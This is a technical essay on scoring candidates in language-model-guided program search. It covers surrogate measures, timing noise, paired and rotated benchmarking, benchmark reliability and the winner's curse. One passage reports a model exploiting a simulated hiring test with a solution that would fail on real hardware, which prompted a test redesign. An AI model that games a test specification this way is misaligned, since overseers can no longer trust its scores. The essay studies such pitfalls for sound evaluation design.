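There is less reason to take few samples when a language model writes the candidates. MAGPIE can produce an edit almost instantly, so running the program takes most of the time. In dmytro's *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, each call to the language model took about three minutes. If the resulting program runs in one second, going from one sample to five adds only about 2% to the time per candidate. A slower measurement method is also easier to justify for this reason.

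### Cheap scores to steer, expensive ones to confirm

Google Cloud's guide to AlphaEvolve lists four ways to obtain a score:

- Direct calculation applies a formula to the candidate's output, for example to add up the length of a delivery route.
- A performance or load test runs the candidate on representative hardware and measures its runtime, throughput or memory use.
- A deterministic surrogate or simulation replaces a measurement that would be expensive or noisy, for example by replaying fixed operating scenarios.
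- Out-of-sample validation trains a predictive model and tests it on data kept out of the training.

For runtime, the choice is usually between the second and third methods. Instruction counts and simulated cycles belong to the third. Google Cloud also wants the same candidate to get the same score every time, which timing on real hardware can't guarantee. To reduce the noise, it suggests doing warm-up runs and taking the best of several timings. An engineer can also fit a model that predicts runtime from earlier measurements, but Google Cloud says such a model needs validation on examples not used to fit it.

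According to Google Cloud, many deployments combine two methods, using a fast one to steer the search and a slow one to confirm the best candidates. Suppose a realistic load test takes ten minutes, the most that Google Cloud recommends for one evaluation. Testing 1,000 candidates one after another would take almost seven days. If a substitute takes one second, the evaluator can score all 1,000 in 17 minutes and load-test the top 20 in another 200, or about three and a half hours in total.

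Running fewer load tests doesn't help if the substitute ranks the fastest program 21st, because that program never gets a load test. The search also uses the substitute to select parents throughout, so the final load test can only choose among descendants of programs that scored well on the substitute. It can reject a bad winner, but it can't recover a good line of programs that the search abandoned early.

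Google Cloud's alternative is an evaluation cascade, which gives every candidate a quick check and runs the full evaluation on promising ones during the search. Its standard design already saves time in a similar way, by measuring performance only after a candidate has passed validity and correctness checks. Adding a quick speed estimate saves more time but is riskier, because the estimate may wrongly reject a promising program.

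### Substitutes that rank programs wrongly

A substitute can mislead a search even if no program exploits it. Suppose the parent is the 100-million-instruction program from the start of this section. A candidate replaces a repeated calculation with a lookup in a large table, which reduces the instruction count to 60 million. The table is too large for the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip, so 500,000 lookups fetch data from main memory. Each of these makes the processor wait 200 cycles.

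| Measure | Parent | Candidate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 100 million | 60 million | 40% lower |
| Simulated cycles, ignoring cache misses | 80 million | 48 million | 40% lower |
| Actual cycles | 80 million | 148 million | 85% higher |
| Runtime | 20 ms | 37 ms | 85% higher |

The first two measures would favour the slower program on every run, so repeating them would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong answer. A simulator can avoid this error by modelling the cache. gem5 offers memory systems from basic to complex, and the engineer has to choose one that resembles the real machine.

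A cycle count would reveal this problem but not a change in clock speed. Some Intel processors slow their clock when they run demanding AVX-512 instructions, which can process 16 numbers at once. If the clock drops from 4 to 3.2 billion cycles per second, a program that needs 10% fewer cycles takes 12.5% longer. Instruction counts are even less reliable for such code, because one wide instruction can replace many ordinary ones without saving a proportional amount of time. Langdon and Hanna (2026) used the instruction count to guide MAGPIE on a program of this type in *Improving a Parallel C++ Intel AVX-512 SIMD Linear Genetic Programming Interpreter*, and found small, non-obvious improvements within hours. It is especially important to confirm gains from such a fitness function by measuring elapsed time.

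Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, tested how well an image-recognition network's accuracy after one epoch, a single pass through the training images, predicted its accuracy after 20 epochs, which takes longer to measure. The goal was accuracy rather than speed. Each candidate was a short program that altered the training images, for example by cropping them. Shrestha and colleagues took the ten candidates with the highest one-epoch accuracy from each search strategy and trained a network with each for 20 epochs. They compared the two scores using rank correlation, which is 1 if both scores put the candidates in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

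| Images | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | MobileNetV2 | 0.470 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 classes) | ResNet | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | −0.024 |

Each figure comes from only about 42 candidates, so the true correlation in the last two rows could be as high as about 0.3, but even then the first epoch would be a poor guide. One reason is that strong changes to the images slow learning at first but can help later. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, unaltered images gave 58% accuracy after one epoch, against 47% for TrivialAugment, a standard method that makes a random change to each image. After 20 epochs, TrivialAugment was ahead, with 80% against 77%.

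Brute-force search, which tested the most candidates on the one-epoch score, did badly in some of these settings. It tried 6,000 combinations of standard image operations on each dataset, while language models wrote 10 or 270 candidates. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, the brute-force candidates chosen for full training had the highest average one-epoch score of the five search strategies but the lowest average accuracy after 20 epochs. They also ranked last with MobileNetV2. On SVHN, where the one-epoch score predicted final accuracy well, brute force ranked in the middle on both measures.

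Shrestha and colleagues explain that when thousands of candidates are scored unreliably, the one with the best score is likely to be greatly overrated. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect. The language models could write any code, while brute force could only combine existing operations, so the brute-force candidates may simply have been worse. Shrestha and colleagues did not fully train a random sample of the brute-force candidates, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

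Another shortcut in the same study, searching on a network that needs less compute, worked much better. When they scored all 6,000 CIFAR-10 candidates after one epoch on both networks, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.853. For the 43 candidates with full training, it was 0.855. Switching networks would therefore have kept most of the order, which shortening the training did not. For runtime, an engineer might find that a cheaper machine ranks programs correctly but a smaller workload does not, or the reverse, so she has to check each shortcut separately.

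To check a substitute, a researcher can measure perhaps 30 candidates with both the substitute and the realistic test, then compare the two rankings. The sample should include candidates with middling scores on the substitute, because good programs that it ranked too low won't be among the leaders. She should repeat the comparison later in the search, since a substitute that worked for simple loops may fail once the candidates use large tables or several cores.

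### A task where simulated cycles are the goal

These problems disappear if the program only has to run on the simulator. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes such a task, which Hume designed as a hiring test for Anthropic. Applicants had to make a slow program finish in as few cycles as possible on an imaginary AI chip, which existed only as a simulator written in Python. According to Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the chip starts one bundle of instructions per cycle and runs its instructions in parallel on separate units for arithmetic, loading, storing and control. Much of the work is therefore fitting more useful instructions into each bundle. An instruction count would not measure this improvement, because repacking the same instructions leaves the count unchanged.

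After Anthropic released the test, dmytro tried it with OpenEvolve and Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025. The starting program took 147,734 cycles. The first four rewrites failed, the fifth took 12,865 cycles, the tenth 2,637 and the twelfth 2,160. The first run of 15 rewrites took about half an hour and cost $3. Another 30 rewrites over two hours only lowered the best result to 2,156 cycles.

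The scores contain no measurement noise. Five of the 45 rewrites took exactly 2,160 cycles and three took 2,156. A single run was enough to establish this difference of less than 0.2%, which could be easy to miss when timing with a clock. The scores were also directly comparable with results from elsewhere, because anyone who runs the same program on this simulator gets the same count.

The search stalled despite exact scores, well short of what was possible. Hume reports that Claude Opus 4.5 eventually reached 1,363 cycles, 37% fewer than OpenEvolve's best. In an earlier attempt, the same Claude model had stopped after concluding that the chip's memory bandwidth allowed nothing faster. When Hume gave it the achievable cycle count, it found a way around the apparent limit. This is only one case, but it supports giving the model a credible target along with its current score.

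Hume's next test showed the other weakness of simulators. He took a difficult optimisation from his work on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and turned it into a simpler problem on a simulated machine. The optimisation involved rearranging data without causing conflicts in the chip's memory. Claude Opus 4.5 found that it could rearrange the whole computation instead of the data. This was an excellent solution to the simulated problem, but Hume notes that it would not have worked in the real case, and he changed the test to rule it out. An evolutionary search that used the first version as a substitute for the real chip would have given this program the same high score on every run.

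## Timing programs on a noisy machine

A program's cycle count on Anthropic's simulated chip is the same on every run, but its measured runtime on real hardware usually varies. An evaluator that times each candidate once will sometimes rank the slower of two programs first, and the search will then build on the slower one. Repeating the measurement removes some of the error, but not the part that is the same in every repeat.

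### Why readings vary

The operating system regularly interrupts a program to run something else. Other programs can also push its data out of the cache, so it has to fetch the data again from slower memory. Processors and graphics chips raise their clock speed when they are cool and lower it when they are hot. On a rented cloud machine, other customers' programs compete for the same memory and sometimes the same processor cores. A program's speed can even depend on where its code and data are placed in memory, because their location affects how well they fit in the cache.

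Most of these effects can only add time. For example, a long interruption can stretch a 20-millisecond run to 40 milliseconds. Measured times therefore cluster just above a minimum, with a long tail on the slow side. Clock speed is an exception, because a cool chip may briefly run faster than it can sustain.

*Duet Benchmarking* (Bulej, Horký and colleagues, 2020) compared a Java test program's average times on a private, otherwise idle server and on a public cloud machine. The gap between the fastest and slowest averages was about 16% of the mean on the server and about 150% in the cloud.

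Timings vary both within a run and between runs. Interruptions and changes in cache contents can affect timings at any moment during a run. The memory layout usually stays fixed throughout a run, so a thousand timings from one run may all share a layout that makes the program unusually fast or slow.

### Minimum, median and mean

Suppose five timings of a candidate program give 20.1, 20.2, 20.2, 20.4 and 26.0 milliseconds, and an interruption slowed the last run. The minimum is 20.1, the median 20.2 and the mean 21.4. A second program that always takes 21 milliseconds would have a lower mean, although the first was faster in four of its five runs.

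The minimum runtime over repeated runs is the least affected by interruptions, which makes it attractive for short calculations on a quiet machine. However, it tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so the comparison is fair only if every program is run the same number of times. A brief rise in clock speed during one run can also determine the result.

Both the minimum and the median can hide slow runs that the program itself causes, for instance by pausing to reclaim unused memory. A program that takes 20 milliseconds in 60% of its runs and 40 in the rest has a minimum and median of 20 but a mean of 28. Ranked by either the minimum or the median, it beats a program that always takes 22, even though it takes more time in total.

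The mean reflects total time but gives every interruption full weight. If the noise were normally distributed, the median would need about 57% more runs than the mean for the same precision. With a long tail of slow runs, the median may need fewer than the mean.

Researchers often combine these statistics. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 102 optimisation tasks from Python libraries, takes the median of many calls within each batch and then averages the medians across batches. Bulej and colleagues use the geometric mean. If a reading lies more than 20% outside the range of the others, they first replace it with its nearest neighbour, but they replace at most one reading per run. For a search, the median is a reasonable default, unless the candidate itself causes the slow runs and its users would notice them.

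### How many repeats a small gain needs

Suppose a candidate is 2% faster than its parent, and single timings have a standard deviation of 3%. The standard deviation measures the typical distance of a reading from the mean. If the evaluator times each program n times and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two means is:

3% × √(2/n)

The table applies this to a true gain of 2%, assuming bell-shaped noise. The last column gives the chance that the measured gain will be statistically significant at the 5% level.

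| Runs of each program | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the slower program looks faster | Chance of a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 32% | 7% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 15% | 18% |
| 18 | 1.0% | 2% | 52% |
| 36 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 81% |

With one run each, the evaluator ranks the two programs wrongly about a third of the time. With 18 runs of each, the true gain is twice the standard error, but the measured gain still fails the test about half the time. Detecting such gains reliably takes about 36 runs of each program. Halving the gain to 1% quadruples that number to about 140.

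These figures assume that each repeat is a fresh sample of all the noise. Suppose the memory layout changes a program's speed by 2% from one start to the next, and readings within a run vary by a further 3%. With r separate starts and k timings after each, the standard error of one program's mean is:

√(2²/r + 3²/(r × k)) %

A hundred timings after a single start give a standard error of 2.0%, while ten timings after each of ten starts give 0.7%. After the first few timings, restarting the program is better than continuing to time the same run.

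SWE-Opt applies this principle by running every workload in several fresh containers (isolated software environments). In each container, it warms up the program until the standard deviation of the last four run times is below 8% of their mean, or until it has done 12 runs. It then times batches of calls, each lasting roughly a third of a second. After at least five batches, it stops once the 90% confidence intervals for the mean runtime and for two measures of memory use are each no wider than 10% of the corresponding mean. It also stops after 12 batches or when its 30 seconds run out.

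A change in runtime counts only if it is at least twice as large as the widest of four relative confidence intervals. The old and new programs each have two intervals, one for variation within containers and one for variation between them. If all four were equally wide, the change would have to be about 4.7 times the standard error of the difference, compared with 1.96 in the usual test. With 3% noise and five batches, an interval would be about 4.4% wide, so gains below 8.8% would not count. Detecting a 2% gain would take about 98 batches, but SWE-Opt allows only 12.

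A strict criterion suits a benchmark meant to avoid false claims, and the experts' changes were large enough to meet it on 93.1% of the tasks. When language models had 50 steps to explore the code and refine their changes, only 14.7 to 17.6% of the tasks showed a detectable change in runtime. In one of the tests where the models could not do this, GPT-5.2's detectable changes made programs slower on average. The undetected changes may include real gains too small for the method to separate from noise.

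Sarıkayak and colleagues ran these tests on a laptop with ten fast and four slower processor cores and assigned each container to a fixed core. Containers on that kind of laptop run inside a virtual machine, so this setting fixes the virtual core but may not fix the physical one. A switch from a fast core to a slow one could still affect the results.

### The SOL-ExecBench protocol

Repeats are most useful after the engineer has removed the variation she can control. Lin and colleagues' protocol for SOL-ExecBench is a good example.

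| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| Lock the chip's clock at 1,500 megahertz | Heat and idle periods would otherwise change the clock speed |
| Run one job at a time on each GPU | Two jobs would compete for memory and computing units |
| Give each submission its own process and a limit of 300 seconds | A crash, endless loop or leftover data cannot affect the next submission |
| Do 10 untimed runs in each trial | Early runs include one-off work, such as loading code |
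| Clear the cache before every timed run | Every run starts by fetching its data from the GPU's main memory |
| Copy the inputs to new addresses for every run | A run cannot reuse data or results from the one before |
| Time 50 runs in each of 3 trials and report the mean across trials | Averaging reduces the noise that remains |

The GPU records the start and end times, so delays in the surrounding Python program affect the measurement less. The software clears the cache by overwriting a 256-megabyte block with zeros. Each measurement takes 180 runs, including the warm-up. For a kernel that lasts a tenth of a millisecond, that is only 18 milliseconds of computing, plus the time for clearing and copying.

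Some of these steps make the readings more consistent but less realistic. In an AI model, a kernel often reads data that the previous kernel has just written, so part of that data may still be in the cache. Clearing the cache can therefore overstate how much a user would gain from reducing memory traffic. Locking the clock can also make the processor run slower than it would for a user, as it did for the GPUs in Amazon's search.

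The protocol also leaves some variation in place. A clock setting cannot stop a chip from slowing down when it overheats or reaches its power limit. The three trials appear to share one process and, if so, averaging them would not remove differences between process starts. The software measures the reference times separately from the submissions, so a change in the machine in between would affect the speedup.

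### When the machine changes during a search

A search can last for hours or days, during which the machine may heat up, receive an update or start sharing its hardware with another heavy workload. Such lasting changes are called drift. Suppose the stored baseline time is 100 milliseconds, and every program then starts taking 8% longer because of drift. A new candidate needs 5% less time than the baseline under the same conditions. The evaluator measures 95 × 1.08 = 102.6 milliseconds, so the candidate looks 2.6% slower than the baseline.

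Speedup computed from the earlier baseline time also ranks the candidate wrongly, because 100/102.6 = 0.975 is below the baseline's score of 1. Extra repeats would give the same wrong result. If the evaluator times the baseline again next to the candidate, it gets 108 milliseconds and the correct speedup of 108/102.6 = 1.053.

Drift toward shorter runtimes is more dangerous for a search than drift toward longer ones. If every program suddenly takes 8% less time, a copy of the incumbent with only a trivial edit will beat the incumbent's stored speedup by about 9%. The search will record a large improvement and may base its next prompts on that edit.

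### What timing the baseline again adds and removes

Timing the baseline next to each candidate introduces the baseline's own noise into every score. Logarithms make it easy to compare this cost with the benefit, because they turn ratios into differences, and a small percentage error becomes a simple addition. Write d for the machine's current slowdown, which affects both programs, and e for the error that belongs to one timing alone:

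ln(measured candidate time) = ln(true candidate time) + d + e_candidate

ln(measured baseline time) = ln(true baseline time) + d + e_baseline

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the logarithm of the measured speedup:

ln(measured speedup) = ln(true speedup) + e_baseline − e_candidate

The shared slowdown d cancels out, but two independent errors remain. If each has a standard deviation of 3%, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 3% ≈ 4.2%.

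With a stored baseline, the error in a score is d + e_candidate. The stored time may also be wrong, but it shifts all scores by the same percentage and so cannot change their order. Let s be the standard deviation of d + e, the same for both programs, and r the correlation between the two programs' total errors. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so the spread of the log ratio is:

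√(s² + s² − 2rs²) = s × √(2(1 − r))

This is smaller than s only if 2(1 − r) is below 1, so r must exceed 0.5. The two errors share only d, so r is the variance of d divided by the variance of d + e. Pairing therefore reduces the noise in a single comparison only if the drift varies more than the separate errors.

| Typical drift | Typical separate error | Correlation | Spread with stored baseline | Spread with paired baseline |
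|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 0 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.10 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 3% | 3% | 0.50 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 8% | 3% | 0.88 | 8.5% | 4.2% |

Pairing also takes twice as many runs. If the engineer used the extra run to time the candidate again, the error from separate timing would shrink, and pairing would give a smaller error only if the correlation were above 0.6.

Pairing becomes more useful as the number of repeats grows, because repeats in quick succession reduce the separate errors but not the drift. In the row with 1% drift, pairing is worse for single timings, but 36 runs reduce the separate error to 0.5%. The spread is then √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.1% with a stored baseline and √2 × 0.5% = 0.7% with pairing. The correlation between the two averages has risen to 0.8. Pairing is therefore usually the better choice for detecting a gain of 2%, even on a fairly stable machine.

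The machine may also change speed between the two timings of a pair. Suppose it slows steadily, so that each run takes 1% longer than the one before. If the evaluator always times the baseline first, every candidate appears 1% slower than it is. Running the programs in the order baseline, candidate, candidate, baseline avoids this error because both run, on average, at the same point in the slowdown.

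Pairing cannot cancel a change that affects the two programs differently. If another job on the machine uses much of the memory bandwidth, a candidate that relies on a large lookup table may slow down by 20% while a baseline that mostly does arithmetic slows down by 1%.

### Running both programs at once

Duet benchmarking, which Bulej and colleagues tested, runs the two programs at the same time on one virtual machine, each on its own virtual core. The programs wait for each other before each measurement so that they start together. An interruption from another tenant should then slow both at the same moment. The evaluator calculates a ratio for each pair of times and averages the ratios.

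A test on several public clouds compared programs with identical copies of themselves, using both duet benchmarking and the standard method, which runs the copies one after the other in random order. The 99% confidence intervals from duet benchmarking were on average 5 times narrower than those from the standard method for a set of Java and Scala programs, and 37 times narrower for the SPEC CPU 2017 programs. Narrowing the interval fivefold with the standard method would take about 25 times as many runs.

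They then shuffled the results, dividing each running time by one measured at an unrelated moment. The improvement almost vanished, falling to factors of 1.02 and 1.03, so the gain had come from the shared interference. By the formula above, intervals five times narrower than the shuffled ones imply a correlation of roughly 0.96. On a private cloud with no competing work, shuffling made almost no difference, so a company with its own quiet machine would gain little from the method.

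Running two programs at once also makes them compete with each other. When the faster one finishes, the slower one has the machine to itself and speeds up, so the measured ratio is too small. Bulej and colleagues calculate that, in an extreme case, a true ratio of 2 would appear as 1.3. They suggest restarting the shorter program until the longer one has finished.

*The Early Microbenchmark Catches the Bug* (2023), a later study of performance tests, gave each version half of the machine's resources and assumed that this exposes both to exactly the same variation. The assumption is plausible for two versions of the same software, but less so if a search has replaced arithmetic with memory lookups. The method also prevents a parallel candidate from using the whole machine. For GPU kernels, it conflicts with the rule of running one job at a time, which is a reason to time the two programs alternately,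 as Oliaro and colleagues did.

### The order of the runs

When a search ends with several good candidates, the order in which the engineer times them can decide which one appears best. Bokhari, Alexander and Wagner (2020), in *Towards Rigorous Validation of Energy Optimisation Experiments*, studied this on Android phones. They measured a small physics library's energy use, restarted and recharged the phone, and then measured the same library again. The second set of readings was significantly lower, so the unchanged program appeared to have improved.

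They then compared five ways to schedule the runs of ten evolved versions and the original. The table illustrates each schedule with three programs, A, B and C. The last column shows how many of the ten versions used significantly less energy than the original, as a range across the five combinations of phone and Android version that had complete data.

| Schedule | Order of the runs | Significant improvements, out of 10 |
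|---|---|---|
| Blocks | restart, AAA, BBB, CCC | 0–5 |
| Blocks with restarts | restart, AAA, restart, BBB, restart, CCC | 1–8 |
| Rounds with restarts | restart, ABC, restart, ABC, restart, ABC | 5–9 |
| Rounds without restarts | restart, ABC, ABC, ABC | 0–9 |
| Rotated rounds | restart, ABC, restart, BCA, restart, CAB | 9–10 |

Additional significant results could be false alarms, so Bokhari and colleagues repeatedly measured the original program alone and divided the measurements among seven imaginary versions according to each schedule. Restarting before each block produced the most false differences, and the rotated schedule produced none. Restarting is meant to give every program the same conditions, but each restart put the phone in a slightly different state. With the rotated schedule, every program runs in each of these states and in every position within a round.

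The experiment measured energy, which also depends on battery voltage, so the size of the effect may not carry over to runtime on a server. The phones' runtimes also varied, from 16 to 18.5 seconds. On any machine that heats up during testing, a program that always runs first gets the coolest chip, and rotating the order removes this advantage without requiring extra runs.

### Gains too small for the measurement

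If a workload hardly uses the code that a candidate improves, even a careful evaluator will measure little change in runtime. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, looked for this problem in GSO and two similar benchmarks, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. All three ask AI agents to speed up real software projects and supply an expert's change for each task as a reference. They timed the experts' changes for all 740 tasks on four types of Google Cloud machine, three times on each.

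Each benchmark originally admitted a task only if the expert's change passed a speed test. GSO requires a speedup of at least 1.2, or 1.1 for some tasks with few tests. SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%, and SWE-fficiency requires a gain of more than twice the standard deviation of the new runtime. The table shows how many changes made the code faster in all 12 replays and how many passed the benchmark's speed test every time. The last two columns give the median over the tasks that the researchers could run.

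| Benchmark | Tasks | Always faster | Always valid | Change in runtime | Standard deviation across replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% | 3.81 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.41 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% | 2.41 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that SWE-Perf's problem is small gains, since its results varied the least, and point out that its workloads are ordinary unit tests, which developers write to check correctness. The explanation is plausible, but the figures do not fully separate small gains from noise. For GSO and SWE-fficiency, the change is calculated directly from the measured speedup. For SWE-Perf, it is the benchmark's own score, which counts only the part of a gain that a statistical test supports, so noisy timings would push it towards zero just as small gains would.

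A task must pass all 12 replays, so one with a 95% chance of passing each replay independently would meet the requirement only 54% of the time. This may explain part of GSO's drop from 91 tasks to 39, because each of a task's selected tests has to reach the required speedup. Some failures may also reflect real differences between processors, which repeated runs on one machine would not reveal.

Small inputs cause the same difficulty in benchmarks of single functions. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,538 tasks from EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury, each with a standard solution and one that is supposed to be faster. EffiBench and Mercury had timed each program once, EvalPerf five times and Enamel six. The researchers ran both solutions 30 times on an otherwise idle computer, and the supposedly faster one was significantly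 faster in only 94 tasks, or 6.1%.

They inspected 308 of the other tasks by hand. In 99 of them, the second solution contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those it was identical to the first. The remaining 209 had changes that could plausibly save time, but the inputs were often too small to show it. For example, in one Enamel task the standard solution tries every combination of three numbers from a list and the faster one needs only pairs, but the longest list in the tests has six numbers.

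Le and colleagues counted a solution as not significantly faster if it was slower, failed the tests or ran out of time, and the results suggest that such cases were common among the other 94%. If the other 94% were all pairs of equally fast programs, a test at the 5% level should have found about 70 of them significant by chance, mostly with small or medium effects. Only two of the 94 significant results had effects that small. Some solutions may have been slower because a more elaborate method can easily take longer on a list of six numbers.

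The researchers then had language models write heavier tests for 1,345 of the tasks that had shown no significant difference. The new tests revealed a significant gain in 24 or 25% of these tasks, depending on the model. Calling a function many times on the same small input, as SWE-Opt's batches do, makes each reading more precise but cannot replace a larger input, because the better algorithm may have no advantage on a small one.

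An engineer can check her evaluator for both problems before starting a search. She can time the baseline against an exact copy of itself to measure the noise, then against a version she knows is faster on the inputs she cares about. If the second comparison shows no clear difference, she needs to make the workload heavier before adding more repeats.

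## Deciding whether a better score is a real improvement

Repeated and paired timings reduce the error in a score but never remove it. A search keeps the best of many such scores, which usually belongs to a fast program whose timing error was also in its favor. The best score therefore tends to overstate that program's speed, an effect known as the winner's curse. This can make a search appear to progress when it hasn't. If an evaluator timed 100 identical copies of a program once each, with noise of 3%, the fastest reading would on average be about 7.5% below the true runtime.

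### The size of the winner's curse

The size of the effect depends on how much the candidates really differ, how noisy the scores are and how many candidates compete. A candidate's lead is how much faster it is than the average candidate, in percent. If the true leads have standard deviation s and the noise is independent of them with standard deviation e, the measured leads have standard deviation √(s² + e²).

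The best of K draws from a bell-shaped distribution lies, on average, κ standard deviations above the mean. The value of κ is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. This gives the measured lead of the best candidate:

measured lead = κ × √(s² + e²)

True differences account for s² of the total variance s² + e². When both distributions are bell-shaped, the same share of any measured lead is real on average:

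real lead = measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

When a search selects the fastest of several candidates, part of the measured lead is usually luck. Suppose the true speeds of 16 candidates have a standard deviation of 2%, and the evaluator times each candidate once, with noise of 3%. If both are normally distributed, the candidate that measures fastest will appear 1.77 × √(2² + 3²) = 6.4% faster than the average candidate, where 1.77 is the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws. True differences account for 4/13 of the variance, so its expected true lead is 4/13 of 6.4%, or 2.0%. Averaging nine timings of each candidate reduces the noise to 1%. The fastest then measures 1.77 × √5 = 4.0% faster on average, and four fifths of that lead, or 3.2%, is real.

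| Candidates | Timings of each | Measured lead of the best | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 9 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 9 | 5.6% | 4.5% |

With better measurement, a search picks a faster program but reports a smaller gain. An engineer who compared two searches by their reported gains would therefore prefer the one with the worse evaluator.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same result for searches guided by language models. Hu and Tang identify it as the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the advantage of selected animals passes to their offspring.

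The engineer cares about how much faster a candidate is than the incumbent, and the average candidate is often slower than the incumbent. Suppose it is 2% slower. With one timing per candidate, the best-scoring of the 16 candidates appears 4.4% faster than the incumbent but is actually no faster. With nine timings each, it appears 2.0% faster and is actually 1.2% faster.

The winner's curse matters little early in a search, when candidates differ widely. If their true runtimes have a spread of 20% and the measurement noise is 3%, 98% of the measured lead is real. The curse becomes serious later, when the large savings have been found and most edits change the runtime by a percent or two.

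The formula may exaggerate the effect of interruptions, which produce many readings that are too slow but none that are much too fast. It better fits errors from memory layout and clock speed, which can go in either direction.

### When the incumbent was lucky

The decision to accept a candidate depends on two measurements:

measured gain = true gain + candidate's luck − incumbent's luck

If the evaluator compares every candidate with a single stored time for the incumbent, any error in that time raises or lowers all their measured gains equally. The error does not change the candidates' ranking, but it can change whether the best one passes the test for replacing the incumbent.

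The incumbent's stored time is also probably too short, because the incumbent was selected for a fast reading. Suppose it really takes 20.0 milliseconds but won with a reading of 19.1, which is about 4.4% too short, as in the example with 16 candidates. The table shows how likely a new candidate is to beat the stored time in a single reading with 3% noise.

| New candidate | Chance if the stored time is right (20.0 ms) | Chance if it is lucky (19.1 ms) |
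|---|---|---|
| 2% faster (19.6 ms) | 75% | 20% |
| Equally fast (20.0 ms) | 50% | 7% |
| 2% slower (20.4 ms) | 26% | 2% |

The current program's lucky time blocks most real improvements, but it blocks an even larger share of false ones, so the candidates that pass are more likely to be really faster. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism "lock-in". They suggest that it makes a simple search more cautious, though it may also keep a program that was chosen partly by luck.

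If the evaluator times the incumbent again for every comparison, an old lucky time can no longer block real improvements, but it also no longer helps reject slower programs. Suppose a search writes one candidate per round, each 1% slower than the incumbent, and the evaluator times both programs once. The candidate looks faster in 41% of rounds. After 100 rounds, the search has accepted about 41 edits with an average measured gain of about 3% each, but the program has become 50% slower. Hu and Tang prove a general version of this result: if every proposal is equally harmful and each comparison uses fresh measurements, performance falls steadily even though every accepted change is measured as a gain.

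A search that keeps an archive is less vulnerable to measurement noise than one that keeps only a single program, because the faster program usually survives alongside one that scored well by chance. But the scores in the archive still determine which programs become parents, so a program with a lucky score will get more descendants than its true speed justifies.

### Evidence from searches that rewrite text

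The most detailed experiments on this problem measured how well language models did a task when given different instructions or other text. They did not time any programs.

In Hu and Tang's main experiment, small Qwen models tried to improve their own instructions. In each round, the model read its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote up to four new versions. The loop scored these on a fixed set of test questions and kept the best one if it got more answers right than the current instruction. After 20 rounds, the researchers compared the final instruction's score on those questions with its accuracy on 600 others. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they seek (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

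With 16 test questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and task. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the score in loops with 16 questions rose by an average of 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

Hu and Tang also checked the formula for the winner's curse, using earlier runs to estimate how much the rewrites really differed. They adjusted the formula because the loop accepts a candidate only when its measured gain is positive, which further favours lucky candidates. For changes accepted in the first round, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 questions, against a prediction of 9.0, and 3.2 points with 64 questions, against a prediction of 3.8. The agreement holds only on average. In one setting the prediction was 5.9 and the result was 1.9, and in another the prediction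 was 7.0 and the result was 12.9, though each result rests on only a handful of accepted changes. For later changes, the overstatement was smaller than the formula implied. Lock-in would produce this pattern, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

They then replaced the simple rule, which accepts any measured gain, with stricter ones. One accepted a rewrite only if its gain was statistically significant at the 5% level. Another chose a rewrite using half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. A third combined the measured gain with an estimate, from earlier runs, of how good a typical rewrite is. The table shows the results for the smaller of two models on TREC, with eight runs per rule. A change counts as harmful if it lowered held-out accuracy.

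| Test questions | Rule | Changes accepted | Harmful changes | Real gain, points | Final score minus held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Any measured gain | 22 | 4 | 13.7 | 17.3 |
| 16 | Significance test | 2 | 0 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 16 | Choose, then confirm | 10 | 0 | 15.8 | 11.3 |
| 16 | Estimate from earlier runs | 12 | 1 | 12.4 | 13.9 |
| 64 | Any measured gain | 35 | 8 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
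| 256 | Any measured gain | 46 | 8 | 24.2 | 1.4 |

The significance test eliminated the harmful changes, but also nearly all the useful ones. Confirmation did slightly better than the simple rule here, but 6.4 points worse on TREC with the larger model. Over all four combinations of model and task, confirmation scored 1.6 points below the simple rule, and the estimate from earlier runs scored 2.1 points below it. Neither difference was significant. The comparison would probably have detected an advantage of about three points, but it could have missed a smaller one.

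On TREC, using more questions helped much more than any stricter rule, although scoring a candidate on 256 questions takes 16 times as much computation as scoring it on 16. On GSM8K, more questions did not significantly raise the real gain, and no version gained more than 3.1 points. Accurate scores cannot help much if the model rarely writes anything better. In separate runs that scored every rewrite on the held-out questions, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction.

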